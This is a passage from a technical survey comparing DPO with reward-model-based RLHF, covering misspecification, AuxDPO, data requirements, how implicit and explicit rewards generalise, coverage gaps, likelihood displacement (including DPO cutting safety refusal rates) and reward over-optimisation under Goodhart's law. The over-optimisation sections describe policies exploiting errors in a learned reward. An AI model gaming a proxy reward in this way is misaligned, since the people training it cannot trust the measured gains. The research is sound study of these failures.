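*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) examines what DPO learns when its policy class is too small. DPO performs the KL projection described earlier, choosing among the implicit rewards that the policy class can express and weighting each pair by how often it is compared in the data. If the class can express the true reward, these weights don't matter, because the true reward fits every pair perfectly. Otherwise DPO has to trade errors on some pairs against errors on others,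 and errors on pairs that are compared more often count for more.

Their main example uses the same one-parameter policy, with no limits on θ. The rewards of A, B and C are 2, 3 and 1, so B is best. At θ = 0 the policy gives each response a third of the time, for an expected reward of 2. Almost all the comparisons are between A and C. Raters favour A by a reward gap of 1, and the policy's implicit reward gap between A and C is βθ, so DPO moves θ from 0 to close to 1/β, which is 0.5 when β = 2.

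The comparisons of A with C give no evidence that B is worse than either, but this policy can raise A's probability relative to C's only by lowering B's relative to C's. B's probability falls from 33.3% to 18.6%, and the expected reward falls from 2 to about 1.88. Every label followed the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward, and more labels of the same kind would not help.

The table shows how the result changes with the mix of comparisons when β is 2 and the data are unlimited.

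| Method and comparisons | θ | A | B | C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, almost all A with C | 0.50 | 50.6% | 18.6% | 30.7% | 1.88 |
| DPO, all pairs equally often | −0.21 | 26.5% | 40.6% | 32.8% | 2.08 |
| DPO, almost all A with B | −0.25 | 25.4% | 41.9% | 32.6% | 2.09 |
| Reward modelling, any of these | −0.33 | 23.0% | 44.8% | 32.1% | 2.13 |

Reward modelling gives the same result each time because an unrestricted reward model can fit all three pairs at once. Once it has learned the true reward, the second stage cannot lower the expected reward below the reference policy's, since the penalty is zero at that policy and the second stage moves away only if the gain in reward at least offsets the penalty. This advantage depends on having enough comparisons involving B. With only a handful, the reward model's estimate of B's value would also be uncertain.

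In this example DPO does worse than the reference policy, whereas when A and B are equally good it only fails to improve on it. Poor coverage and imperfect optimisation, two common explanations for DPO's failures, don't apply here, because the reference policy gives every response a reasonable chance and the result describes the exact minimum of the loss. However, a single parameter is an extreme restriction. In a large network, the size of the effect depends on how strongly training on one pair changes the probabilities of other responses, which we can't tell from this example.

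### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues also propose a correction. When β is large, the policy stays close to the reference policy, and a reward affects the best choice of parameters only through its average product with the gradient of the reference policy's log-probabilities. One can therefore add any quantity $\delta(x,y)$ to the reward without changing the best policy, to a close approximation, as long as

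$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\delta(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]=0.$$

Their method, *AuxDPO*, adds such a δ to the implicit reward of each response and trains these auxiliary variables together with the policy. The variables account for the part of the true reward that the policy class cannot represent, so that part no longer distorts the policy's parameters.

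In the example, the constraint requires A and B to have the same δ. The true rewards of 2, 3 and 1 then split into implicit rewards of −0.5, 0.5 and 0 and auxiliary values of 2.5, 2.5 and 1. When β = 2, the implicit rewards correspond to θ = −0.25, regardless of which pairs the developer compares most often. The expected reward is 2.09, slightly below the 2.13 from reward modelling, because the method relies on an approximation that becomes exact only as β grows.

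This is harder to apply to a language model. AuxDPO adds a variable δ for each response in each comparison. Since a full network usually has far more parameters than the data set has responses, setting every δ to zero may be the only way to satisfy the constraint exactly. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues instead penalise violations within each batch and keep the variables from shrinking to zero. Their experiments on these models therefore test a looser method than the one their theorem covers.

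Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned either on UltraFeedback or on preference pairs made from MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each, and then tested on held-out MMLU-Pro questions. The original model answered 25.4% of these correctly.

| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPOP, another variant of DPO | 32.6% | 48.3% |
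| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

A second test measured how often three models scored the preferred response above the rejected one. AuxDPO improved on DPO in all twelve combinations of model, benchmark and training data. The largest differences came on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, after training on UltraFeedback. DPO left the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, about 8% less accurate than before training, while AuxDPO made it 18% more accurate. IPO did slightly better than AuxDPO in one combination.

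If a limited policy class causes DPO's errors, AuxDPO should help most when the developer trains few parameters. Gopalan and colleagues report a significant advantage for AuxDPO when they trained only the last block or a small set of added weights, which supports their explanation. But AuxDPO also changes the loss in ways that could help for other reasons. The experiments also didn't include reward modelling, so they don't show whether AuxDPO reaches the policy that reward modelling would have found.

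### How much data each method needs

With a finite number of comparisons, the size of a model class matters even when the class contains the right answer, because a larger class leaves more to estimate. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, gave an early comparison on this basis. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of $d_R$ features and that the policy's log-probabilities, before rescaling, are a weighted sum of $d_P$ features. With $n$ comparisons, and leaving aside the cost of the KL penalty itself, the expected reward falls short of the maximum by an amount of order

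$$\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}\ \text{ for reward modelling}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{d_P}{\beta n}\ \text{ for DPO}.$$

For a fixed β, DPO's shortfall shrinks faster as the data grow, but the part caused by the penalty remains. A smaller β reduces that part but increases the estimation error. The best compromise is a β of order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, which gives a shortfall of the same order. How the methods compare then depends on the number of features. If the policy has four times as many features as the reward, DPO needs roughly four times as many comparisons to do equally well.

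Nika and colleagues also considered the case where the true reward lies outside the reward class, at most ε away. Their bound for reward modelling then includes an extra 2ε term that more data can't remove. DPO can avoid this term if its policy class is adequate and β shrinks as the amount of data grows. This agrees with Shi and colleagues' result for a limited reward class.

Shi and colleagues showed that DPO can need more data than reward modelling even when both models have the same number of features. In their task, a response has two tokens, and the reward for the first depends on only $k$ of its $d$ features. The best policy must also account for what is likely to follow the first token, and they chose the features so that doing this requires all $d$. They measure error as the average squared difference between the true and fitted reward gaps on the $n$ compared pairs. A reward model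 restricted to $k$ nonzero weights has an error of order $k\log d/n$. For DPO, no estimator can guarantee an error below order $d/n$ once $n$ is larger than about $d^2$. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, $k\log d$ is about 69, so DPO's error would be about 14 times as large, ignoring constants.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on a special design. Every response in the data repeats one token twice, both methods know the correct weights for the second token, and each position has its own weights. By contrast, in the standard models that Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, a policy uses the same output weights at every position, with a separate set for each token in the vocabulary. A reward model applies a single set of weights to its internal representation of the complete response.

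The estimator is also unusual, because developers normally fit reward models with the plain Bradley–Terry loss, for which the same theory guarantees only an error of order $d/n$, no better than DPO's. Finding the best $k$ features exactly is impractical for large models. Shi and colleagues offer a method that needs less computation and penalises the absolute size of the weights, but its guaranteed error is of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. That bound is larger than $d/n$ at the sample sizes where the lower bound for DPO applies, so the theorem doesn't establish an advantage for this method.

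The advantage also shrinks when more features matter. Shi and colleagues cite an estimate that an effective reward model uses between 4.2% and 7.5% of its features. If 5% of 4,096 features matter, $k\log d$ is about 1,700, and the advantage falls from a factor of 14 to about 2.4.

Using GPT-2-large, Shi and colleagues trained an explicit reward and DPO's implicit reward on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, labelled for overall quality or for safety. The explicit reward did better when data were scarce. Neither was trained with an estimator designed for sparse rewards, so something other than sparsity could explain the difference. Razin and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy of implicit rewards to their greater dependence on the specific tokens in a response.

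## How explicit and implicit rewards generalise to new responses

A reward that fits the recorded comparisons is useful only if it also ranks responses that no rater has seen. Explicit and implicit rewards differ here more than their construction would suggest. A developer can build both from the same language model and train them on the same comparisons with the same loss. The difference lies in how the score comes out of the network, which turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers, the *hidden representation* $h(x,y)$. The explicit reward applies one set of weights $u$ to it, while the implicit reward adds up log-ratios for the individual tokens $y_k$, each given the tokens before it:

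$$r_{\text{explicit}}(x,y)=u\cdot h(x,y),\qquad r_{\text{implicit}}(x,y)=\beta\sum_k\log\frac{\pi(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})}.$$

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, found early evidence that implicit rewards generalise less well than explicit ones to data unlike their training data. They trained both rewards on one of three preference data sets, using three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and measured how often each reward scored the preferred response higher. On held-out comparisons from the same data set, the two did about equally well, with the explicit reward ahead in 52% of experiments. On other data sets, the explicit reward was ahead in over 90%. It was also more accurate in two settings that changed only one thing, either replacing Reddit posts with news articles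 or using responses from a different model. Across all five settings where the test data differed from the training data, the implicit reward was 3% less accurate on average and 7% at worst.

Lin and colleagues also used each reward to label new pairs of responses for two more rounds of DPO. The policy's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward and to 11.1% with the implicit one.

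### Why the implicit reward depends on wording

Razin and colleagues looked for the cause in what a single training step does to the score of a response outside the data. To keep the algebra manageable, they held the hidden representations fixed and trained only the final weights. After a step on a comparison between $y_w$ and $y_l$, the explicit reward of a new response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ changes by

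$$\Delta r_{\text{explicit}}(\bar x,\bar y)=\eta\, g\; h(\bar x,\bar y)\cdot\big(h(x,y_w)-h(x,y_l)\big),$$

where η is the learning rate and $g$ is a positive weight, larger when the reward ranks the pair wrongly. The score rises if the new response's representation is closer to the preferred response's than to the rejected one's. Because these representations largely capture meaning, training on "Yes, I do" can raise the score of "Certainly, I agree", although the two have almost no words in common.

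The change in a new response's implicit reward is a sum over every pairing of a token in that response with a token in one of the training responses. Each pairing contributes the similarity of two hidden representations, multiplied by a coefficient between −2 and 2. When the training token comes from the preferred response, the coefficient is positive if the two tokens are identical but can be negative if they differ. The negative terms are largest when each token would have been likely in the other's place, as synonyms often are.

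Suppose a model answers a prompt with "Yes" 60% of the time, "Sure" 30%, "No" 9% and "Nope" 1%, and a rater prefers "Yes" to "No". Training raises the output weights for "Yes" and lowers those for "No". If "Yes" rises to 73.1% and "No" falls to 4.0%, then "Sure" falls to 22.2% and "Nope" to 0.7%. "Sure" and "Nope" have each lost 26% of their probability, so their implicit rewards are equal, and the implicit reward does not distinguish agreement from disagreement in words it was not trained on. Razin and colleagues proved more generally that, for one-token responses and fixed representations, the implicit reward stays at 50% accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens, however good the representations are. The explicit reward can rank such pairs correctly if the representations separate them.

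The implicit reward can do worse than chance on longer responses, because making the preferred wording more likely and the rejected wording less likely shifts probability away from paraphrases of the preferred response and toward paraphrases of the rejected one.

### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

Razin and colleagues tested this on prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agree, which they labelled as preferred, and four that disagree. Both rewards, trained on four small language models, ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases of the responses, the explicit reward remained perfect, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time, which means it almost always scored the responses that disagree higher.

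A larger experiment trained all the weights of six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained one set of rewards on UltraFeedback's general requests. They tested it on responses that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish, and on mathematics and code. They trained a second set on RewardMATH, a collection of mathematics solutions. To test this set on a change of wording, they used mathematics problems from another benchmark, and to test it on a change of subject, they used chat and code.

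| Training data | Test | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same data set | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | New wording or language | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same data set | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics in new wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

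The explicit reward handled changes in wording better than the implicit reward, as the analysis predicts. After training on mathematics, the implicit reward performed close to chance on problems from a different benchmark. But after training on chat, it was ten points better than the explicit reward on mathematics and code, which the analysis does not explain. The tie in the last row is less informative, since neither reward did much better than chance.

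The first row conflicts with Lin and colleagues, who found no clear difference on data like the training set. Razin and colleagues attribute their gap to test responses that resemble the training responses in meaning but use different words. That explanation should also apply to Lin and colleagues' data, so differences in the models or training settings may partly explain the conflict. Razin and colleagues also tested two other possible causes, but the gap remained both when they removed the reference policy from the implicit reward and when they trained the explicit reward on the representations of all tokens instead of only the complete response.

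*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether reward models can follow a wide range of preferences, shows a difference in the same direction. The implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter DPO model from the Tülu 3 series scored 55.4 on average, while four explicit reward models of similar size scored between 61.9 and 70.0. These models learned from different data, so the scores are weaker evidence about the effect of the reward's form than the controlled comparisons are.

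### Is judging easier than generating?

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, starting from the trained policies. In practice, training a reward model and then using it to train a policy usually works better than training the policy directly on the comparisons. This is surprising because the reward model is trained only on those comparisons, and sampling from the policy adds no human judgments, so the extra step can lose information but not add any. In theory, the two methods also reach the same policy when their model classes correspond.

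To isolate the reason, they trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts by both routes, using the DPO loss for each. In the direct route, the policy learned from the human comparisons. In the other, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the same comparisons scored them, and the policy learned from the pair with the highest and lowest scores. With the same starting model and number of steps, the second route produced better summaries according to GPT-4o. It also improved a policy already trained with ordinary DPO. Nearly tripling the number of sampled pairs hardly helped further, which is evidence against the idea that extra samples simply make a good policy easier to find.

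Swamy and colleagues propose that judging a summary is a simpler task than writing one. Large networks tend to find simple functions from relatively few examples, even when they could represent complicated ones. The first stage of two-stage training therefore finds a simple reward, and the second considers only policies that are best for some simple reward, while DPO has to search among all policies. Because this argument depends on limited data, the advantage of two-stage training should disappear with unlimited comparisons.

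Several results fit the view that a separate reward model helps because judging a summary is easier than writing one. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries about as well as one of the same size, which suggests that judging is easy. When summaries had only two words, so that writing them took almost no planning, training with a separate reward model added about one percentage point at most. It added nothing when the score was ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a summary written by a person. Judging by that score requires knowing the person's summary, and a model that knows it could write it out. Neither test settles the cause. Two-word summaries also leave less room for varied wording, so an explanation based on wording would predict a smaller gain too.

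The same idea might explain why implicit rewards are less accurate. Swamy and colleagues found that explicit rewards were more accurate on held-out comparisons, and they attributed this to the greater complexity of what a policy has to learn. On this account, the implicit reward ranks responses poorly because its network must learn to generate good responses as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues refute this version of the idea.

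Their theorem concerns tasks where each response is either correct or incorrect, and a reward must score every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one. They proved that an implicit reward can do this while the policy's probability of giving a correct response grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If δ is 1 and β is 0.1, that limit is about 22,000. So if the reference policy produced a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the trained policy could rank every pair correctly and still produce one only once in 45 million attempts.

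The accompanying experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but computer scientists believe that finding one is hard in general. Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-1B on pairs of valid and invalid routes. The implicit reward ranked 99.3% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward. When they asked the model behind the implicit reward to generate routes, it produced no correct ones, even for networks it had seen in training.

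Learning to judge therefore doesn't require learning to generate. The experiment doesn't refute the claim about trained policies, and Razin and colleagues accept that the difference in difficulty between judging and generating may help explain why reward modelling produces better policies. The experiment also provides little evidence about how many comparisons each reward needs, the subject of Swamy and colleagues' statistical argument. Its responses were lists of points with no paraphrases, so the account based on wording would not predict a gap there either.

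### Responses that the comparisons leave out

Paraphrases are at least close to something in the data. Training can also move a policy towards responses that have no counterpart there, and the two methods handle this differently. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, analyse the problem in terms of *coverage*, which measures how well the comparison data represent the responses that a trained policy might give. They assume that the reference policy generated the data. *Global coverage* then means that some constant $C$ satisfies

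$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C$$

for every policy, prompt and response. *Local coverage* requires this only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy.

Suppose responses A and B are equally good, and the reference policy gives each half the time and never gives a third response, Z. Raters comparing A with B split evenly, so the reference policy already fits the data perfectly. A policy that gives A and B 5% of the time each and Z 90% of the time fits just as well, because the log-ratios of A and B have fallen by the same amount. The DPO loss is 0.693 for both policies, although the second has an infinite KL divergence from the reference policy and Z could be any response. A real language model gives every response some probability, so the divergence would be finite. If the reference policy gave Z one time in a million, the divergence would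 be about 12, and the DPO loss would still be 0.693.

Song and colleagues proved that without global coverage DPO has no performance guarantee, even when its implicit rewards are nearly exact for the responses that the reference policy produces. The same holds for IPO. Reward modelling can work with only local coverage, because its second stage samples from the current policy and penalises Z once the policy starts to produce it. If the reward model's scores all lie between −R and R, the final policy's divergence from the reference policy is at most 2R/β.

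How much protection this gives depends on β. With scores between −3 and 3 and a β of 1, a badly mistaken reward model could multiply the odds of Z by at most $e^6$, or about 400, raising them from one in a million to one in 2,500. With a β of 0.1 the limit is $e^{60}$, which is too high to matter in practice, so the score the reward model gives Z matters more than the penalty.

Song and colleagues' method, HyPO, trains on the comparisons as DPO does but adds the missing penalty, a KL divergence measured on responses sampled from the current policy. For a summarisation model with 2.8 billion parameters, it reduced the divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate judged by GPT-4 from 44.4% to 50.5%, which is still below published results for PPO. Swamy and colleagues found a gap even when both of the routes they compared used the same form of regularisation, so coverage seems to be only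 part of the explanation.

### When the preferred response becomes less likely

A milder version of the move to Z is common in DPO training. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines *likelihood displacement* as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while training reduces the loss. The table shows how this can happen for one comparison with a β of 0.1.

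| | Preferred response | Rejected response | All others | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0.693 |
| After, without displacement | 50% | 5% | 45% | 0.585 |
| After, with displacement | 5% | 0.5% | 94.5% | 0.585 |

In both outcomes the preferred response is ten times as likely as the rejected one, so the loss and the ranking by implicit reward are the same. A developer who checked only these would miss that the second policy gives the preferred response half as often as before. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) also reported this pattern, with the probabilities of both responses falling as a small Pythia model was trained on HH-RLHF.

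Displacement can be the correct result of training. In the earlier example with responses worth 2, 1 and 0 (A, B and C), suppose the reference policy gives all three equally often but raters compare only B and C. If the model's features place B midway between A and C, the model can infer A's value from those comparisons. With a β of 1, the best policy gives A 66.5% of the time and lowers B, which raters tend to prefer to C, from 33.3% to 24.5%. Song and colleagues give a similar example and found the same behaviour in a simulation with 100 responses, where both DPO and reward modelling raised the probability of the best response although the data never included it. When the responses had no features in common, DPO still raised the probability of unseen responses but did not tend to favour the best one.

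The probability that a preferred response loses during training can also go to responses that mean the opposite. Razin, Malladi and colleagues trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as little as 0.03, but most of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as lower-case "yes". When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose sharply.

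They trace this to the output weights. Training shifts the hidden representation in the direction of the preferred token's weights minus the rejected token's, and other tokens gain according to how well their weights match that direction. Suppose "No" is preferred to "Never", and each token has two weights, one for agreement and one for emphasis, with "No" at (−1, 0), "Never" at (−1.5, 1) and "Yes" at (1, 0). "No" minus "Never" is (0.5, −1), which points slightly towards agreement because "Never" expresses stronger disagreement than "No". If the model starts with "No" at 85%, "Yes" at 10% and "Never" at 5%, one full step in that direction gives 74.8%, 23.9% and 1.3%. The step makes "No" more likely relative to "Never", as intended, but it also makes "Yes" more likely relative to both.

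The theory predicts more displacement when the model represents the two responses more similarly. Razin, Malladi and colleagues turned this into a score based on hidden representations, which correctly ordered subsets of UltraFeedback by how much DPO lowered the probability of the preferred responses. The edit distance between the two responses did not order the subsets correctly.

Safety training is especially exposed to displacement, because a model that already refuses most dangerous requests tends to give raters two refusals to compare. To test this, Razin, Malladi and colleagues sampled pairs of responses to unsafe prompts from two models and had an AI judge prefer refusals. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. DPO on these pairs reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%, although every comparison between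 a refusal and a compliant answer had favoured the refusal. Training on only the 5% of pairs that scored as least similar prevented the fall. They note that DPO often works well for general instructions, which suggests that displacement is frequently harmless in that setting. It is more likely to do harm in mathematics because, as *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out, only a few responses to a problem are correct. Probability that leaves a correct solution can therefore easily move to a wrong one.

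A common remedy is to add a supervised term to the loss that directly rewards a higher probability for the preferred response. This also prevented the fall in refusals, though filtering raised the refusal rate more. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), the probability of preferred responses fell little under an objective with such a term, but the study did not test whether it would have fallen further without the term. The remedy may make the implicit reward less accurate. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) compared several methods on UltraFeedback and on data sets that the models had not trained on. DPO with a supervised term and DPOP, a variant designed to prevent displacement, lost more ranking accuracy than the other methods.

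## What happens when a model is optimised on the learned objective

Ranking accuracy measures how well a learned reward ranks a fixed set of responses, usually ones that resemble its training data. Training a policy on the reward changes which responses are scored, because the policy moves towards whatever scores highest. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward overestimates it. Researchers use the term *over-optimisation* for cases where the learned reward keeps rising while the true value of the responses stalls or falls. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

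### How selection finds the errors

The simplest way to optimise a reward is *best-of-n* sampling, which draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest fitted reward. Suppose the true values of the responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the fitted reward adds an independent error with the same distribution. This reward orders 75% of random pairs correctly, about as well as the explicit rewards that Razin and colleagues trained and tested on UltraFeedback. The best of 1,000 responses has an average fitted reward of 4.6 but an average true value of only 2.3, because the error accounts for the other half. That true value is still above the mean of 0, and a larger n always raises it a little more.

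The true value falls only if the reward is badly wrong about some responses. Suppose that one response in a thousand has a true value of −3 but a fitted reward of 10. Held-out comparisons would rarely include such a response, and it would lower the reward's accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. Its effect on selection is much larger:

| Responses sampled | Average fitted reward of the one chosen | Average true value |
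|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 8.0 | −1.1 |

A sample of 1,000 contains at least one of these responses 63% of the time, and selection picks it whenever it appears.

### A simulated test with a known objective

Measuring this effect with people would take a very large number of judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a model. Their "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project, defined the true objective. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They optimised against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored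 the resulting responses with the gold model.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy score continued to climb. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The gold score closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each set-up. The first constant reflects the early gains and the second how quickly the proxy's errors erode them. Under these formulas, best-of-n sampling reaches its peak at $d = a/2b$ and has lost its whole gain at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and loses its gain at 2.7 times the distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it held when they raised n to 60,000.

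Larger proxy reward models led to higher gold scores, as did training them on more comparisons, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat chance. Increasing the policy from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters hardly changed the divergence at which the gold score peaked.

The KL penalty protected the policy less than it was meant to. Most of Gao and colleagues' runs had no penalty. Adding one did not improve the gold score at any given divergence, and only made the policy stop earlier on the same curve. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings. If it holds more widely, the penalty coefficient β helps only developers who already know roughly where the gold score peaks, which they cannot tell from the learned reward.

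Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Independent noise, as in the first example above, can explain why the true score lags behind the proxy, but not why it falls.

In the simulation, the gold model's labels match its own scores perfectly, so the experiment leaves out any difference between what raters choose and what they intend. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. Their curves show how much is lost between the labels and the policy, but a real project would also lose something between the raters' intention and their labels.

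### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but it shows the same pattern. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, a direct method whose loss stops falling once the gap reaches a set margin. They tried seven values of β for each method, and GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with those in the data set.

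As the policies moved further from the reference policy, their win rates rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$ did about as well, so the evidence that win rates rise and then fall is stronger than the evidence for any one formula. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once. IPO deteriorated least, as one would expect from a loss that sets a finite target for each comparison.

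Under the loosest constraints, performance peaked about a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, then declined. Penalising length changed the curve but did not prevent the decline, so wordiness was not the only feature the models exploited.

A developer watching the usual training statistics would probably have missed the peak in win rate. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward was clearly related to the win rate. The falling probability of preferred responses was not a simple warning sign either, because win rates first improved as that probability fell and declined only later.

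Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the coverage gaps described in the previous section, which let DPO shift probability to responses nobody has judged.

### How far more comparisons help

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curve changes with the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Suppose that the true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, that a learner has $M$ comparisons, and that the policy may diverge from the reference policy by at most $K$. They proved that the average gain in true reward is at most

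$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the probability that a given response suits a new prompt.

The second term comes from counting the relevant responses. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the new prompt. The data contain no information about any others, so the learner can do no better than find the best of $2pM$ random draws. The expected maximum of $N$ normal draws grows very slowly, roughly as $\sqrt{2\log N}$. Once $K$ exceeds $\log(2pM)$, further divergence cannot raise the bound and risks over-optimisation. Doubling the number of comparisons justifies only about 0.7 more units of KL divergence.

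To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs, and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed language model and recorded the highest gold score. For the smallest proxy, a line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak and a line in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so this test hardly separates the two. It does rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, which fitted far worse. The same slow growth appeared when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

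These results concern the best point on the curve, which a developer without a gold model would have to find another way. The experiments involved no human labels or policy training. In the theory, judging one response gives no information about another, whereas a real reward model generalises between similar responses.

### Trained policies compared

Since both methods can over-optimise, researchers have also compared the policies that developers would use. Comparisons of DPO with PPO usually change both the loss and the training data, as DPO learns from a fixed dataset of responses while PPO learns from responses generated during training.

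In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, with DPO and with PPO on the same five preference data sets. PPO had the higher average score across 11 benchmarks for every data set, but only by 0.1 to 1.2 points, with a mean of 0.7. Compared with DPO, it gained most in coding (2.9 points) and lost 2.5 points in truthfulness. The choice of data mattered much more, with the average score of the DPO models ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 data sets.

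Their tests also show that a reward model's accuracy is only loosely related to the performance of the policy trained with it. Training a 13-billion-parameter reward model on a wider mix of data raised its score on RewardBench, a test of ranking accuracy, from 61.0 to 79.8. The policy trained with the more accurate model did slightly worse, averaging 61.6, compared with 62.2 for the policy trained with the less accurate one.

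*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) includes *iterated DPO*, which helps to separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the source of the responses. In this method, the current model writes new responses, a reward model labels them, and DPO trains on the results. The table gives the paper's scores for Llama-2-7B, which come from reward models not used in training.

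| Method | Responses used | HH-RLHF score | Safe responses on SafeRLHF | Helpfulness on SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Fixed | 0.611 | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterated DPO | Fresh | 0.678 | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | Fresh | 0.718 | 99.5% | +1.69 |

On HH-RLHF, moving from DPO to iterated DPO closed 63% of the gap to PPO. On SafeRLHF, which labels safety and helpfulness separately, the same change closed the gap in safety but not in helpfulness. Fresh samples therefore seem to explain part of PPO's advantage, but iterated DPO also adds a reward model, so the comparison doesn't isolate their effect.

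Xu and colleagues ran PPO and iterated DPO on newly sampled responses but did not have people judge those responses, so the reward model's mistakes could persist. Gao and colleagues considered collecting new human comparisons and retraining the reward model $k$ times during optimisation. If their formula held within each round and the distances added up across rounds, the final true score would rise by $b\,d\log k$. They did not test this prediction.

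*Understanding the Performance Gap between Online and Offline Alignment Algorithms* (Tang et al., 2024) also compared methods that use fixed data with methods that sample during training. The experiment by Swamy and colleagues in the previous section used the DPO loss throughout and got better summaries from sampled pairs, which suggests that the improvement came from the samples and their new labels rather than from any advantage of PPO's loss.

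How well researchers tune a method can matter as much as which method they use. In a programming test by Xu and colleagues, a basic version of PPO reduced the share of introductory problems a model solved from 38.6% to 18.0%. After changes that included much larger batches, PPO raised the share to 44.4%. Programs checked the answers, so the test measures how well PPO optimises a known reward, not how well it recovers a rater's objective.

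The result also depends on the starting model. When Xu and colleagues applied DPO to a model fine-tuned on unrelated instructions, it gave safe responses 55.4% of the time. When they fine-tuned the model on safe responses from the preference data before applying DPO, the figure was 71.8%.

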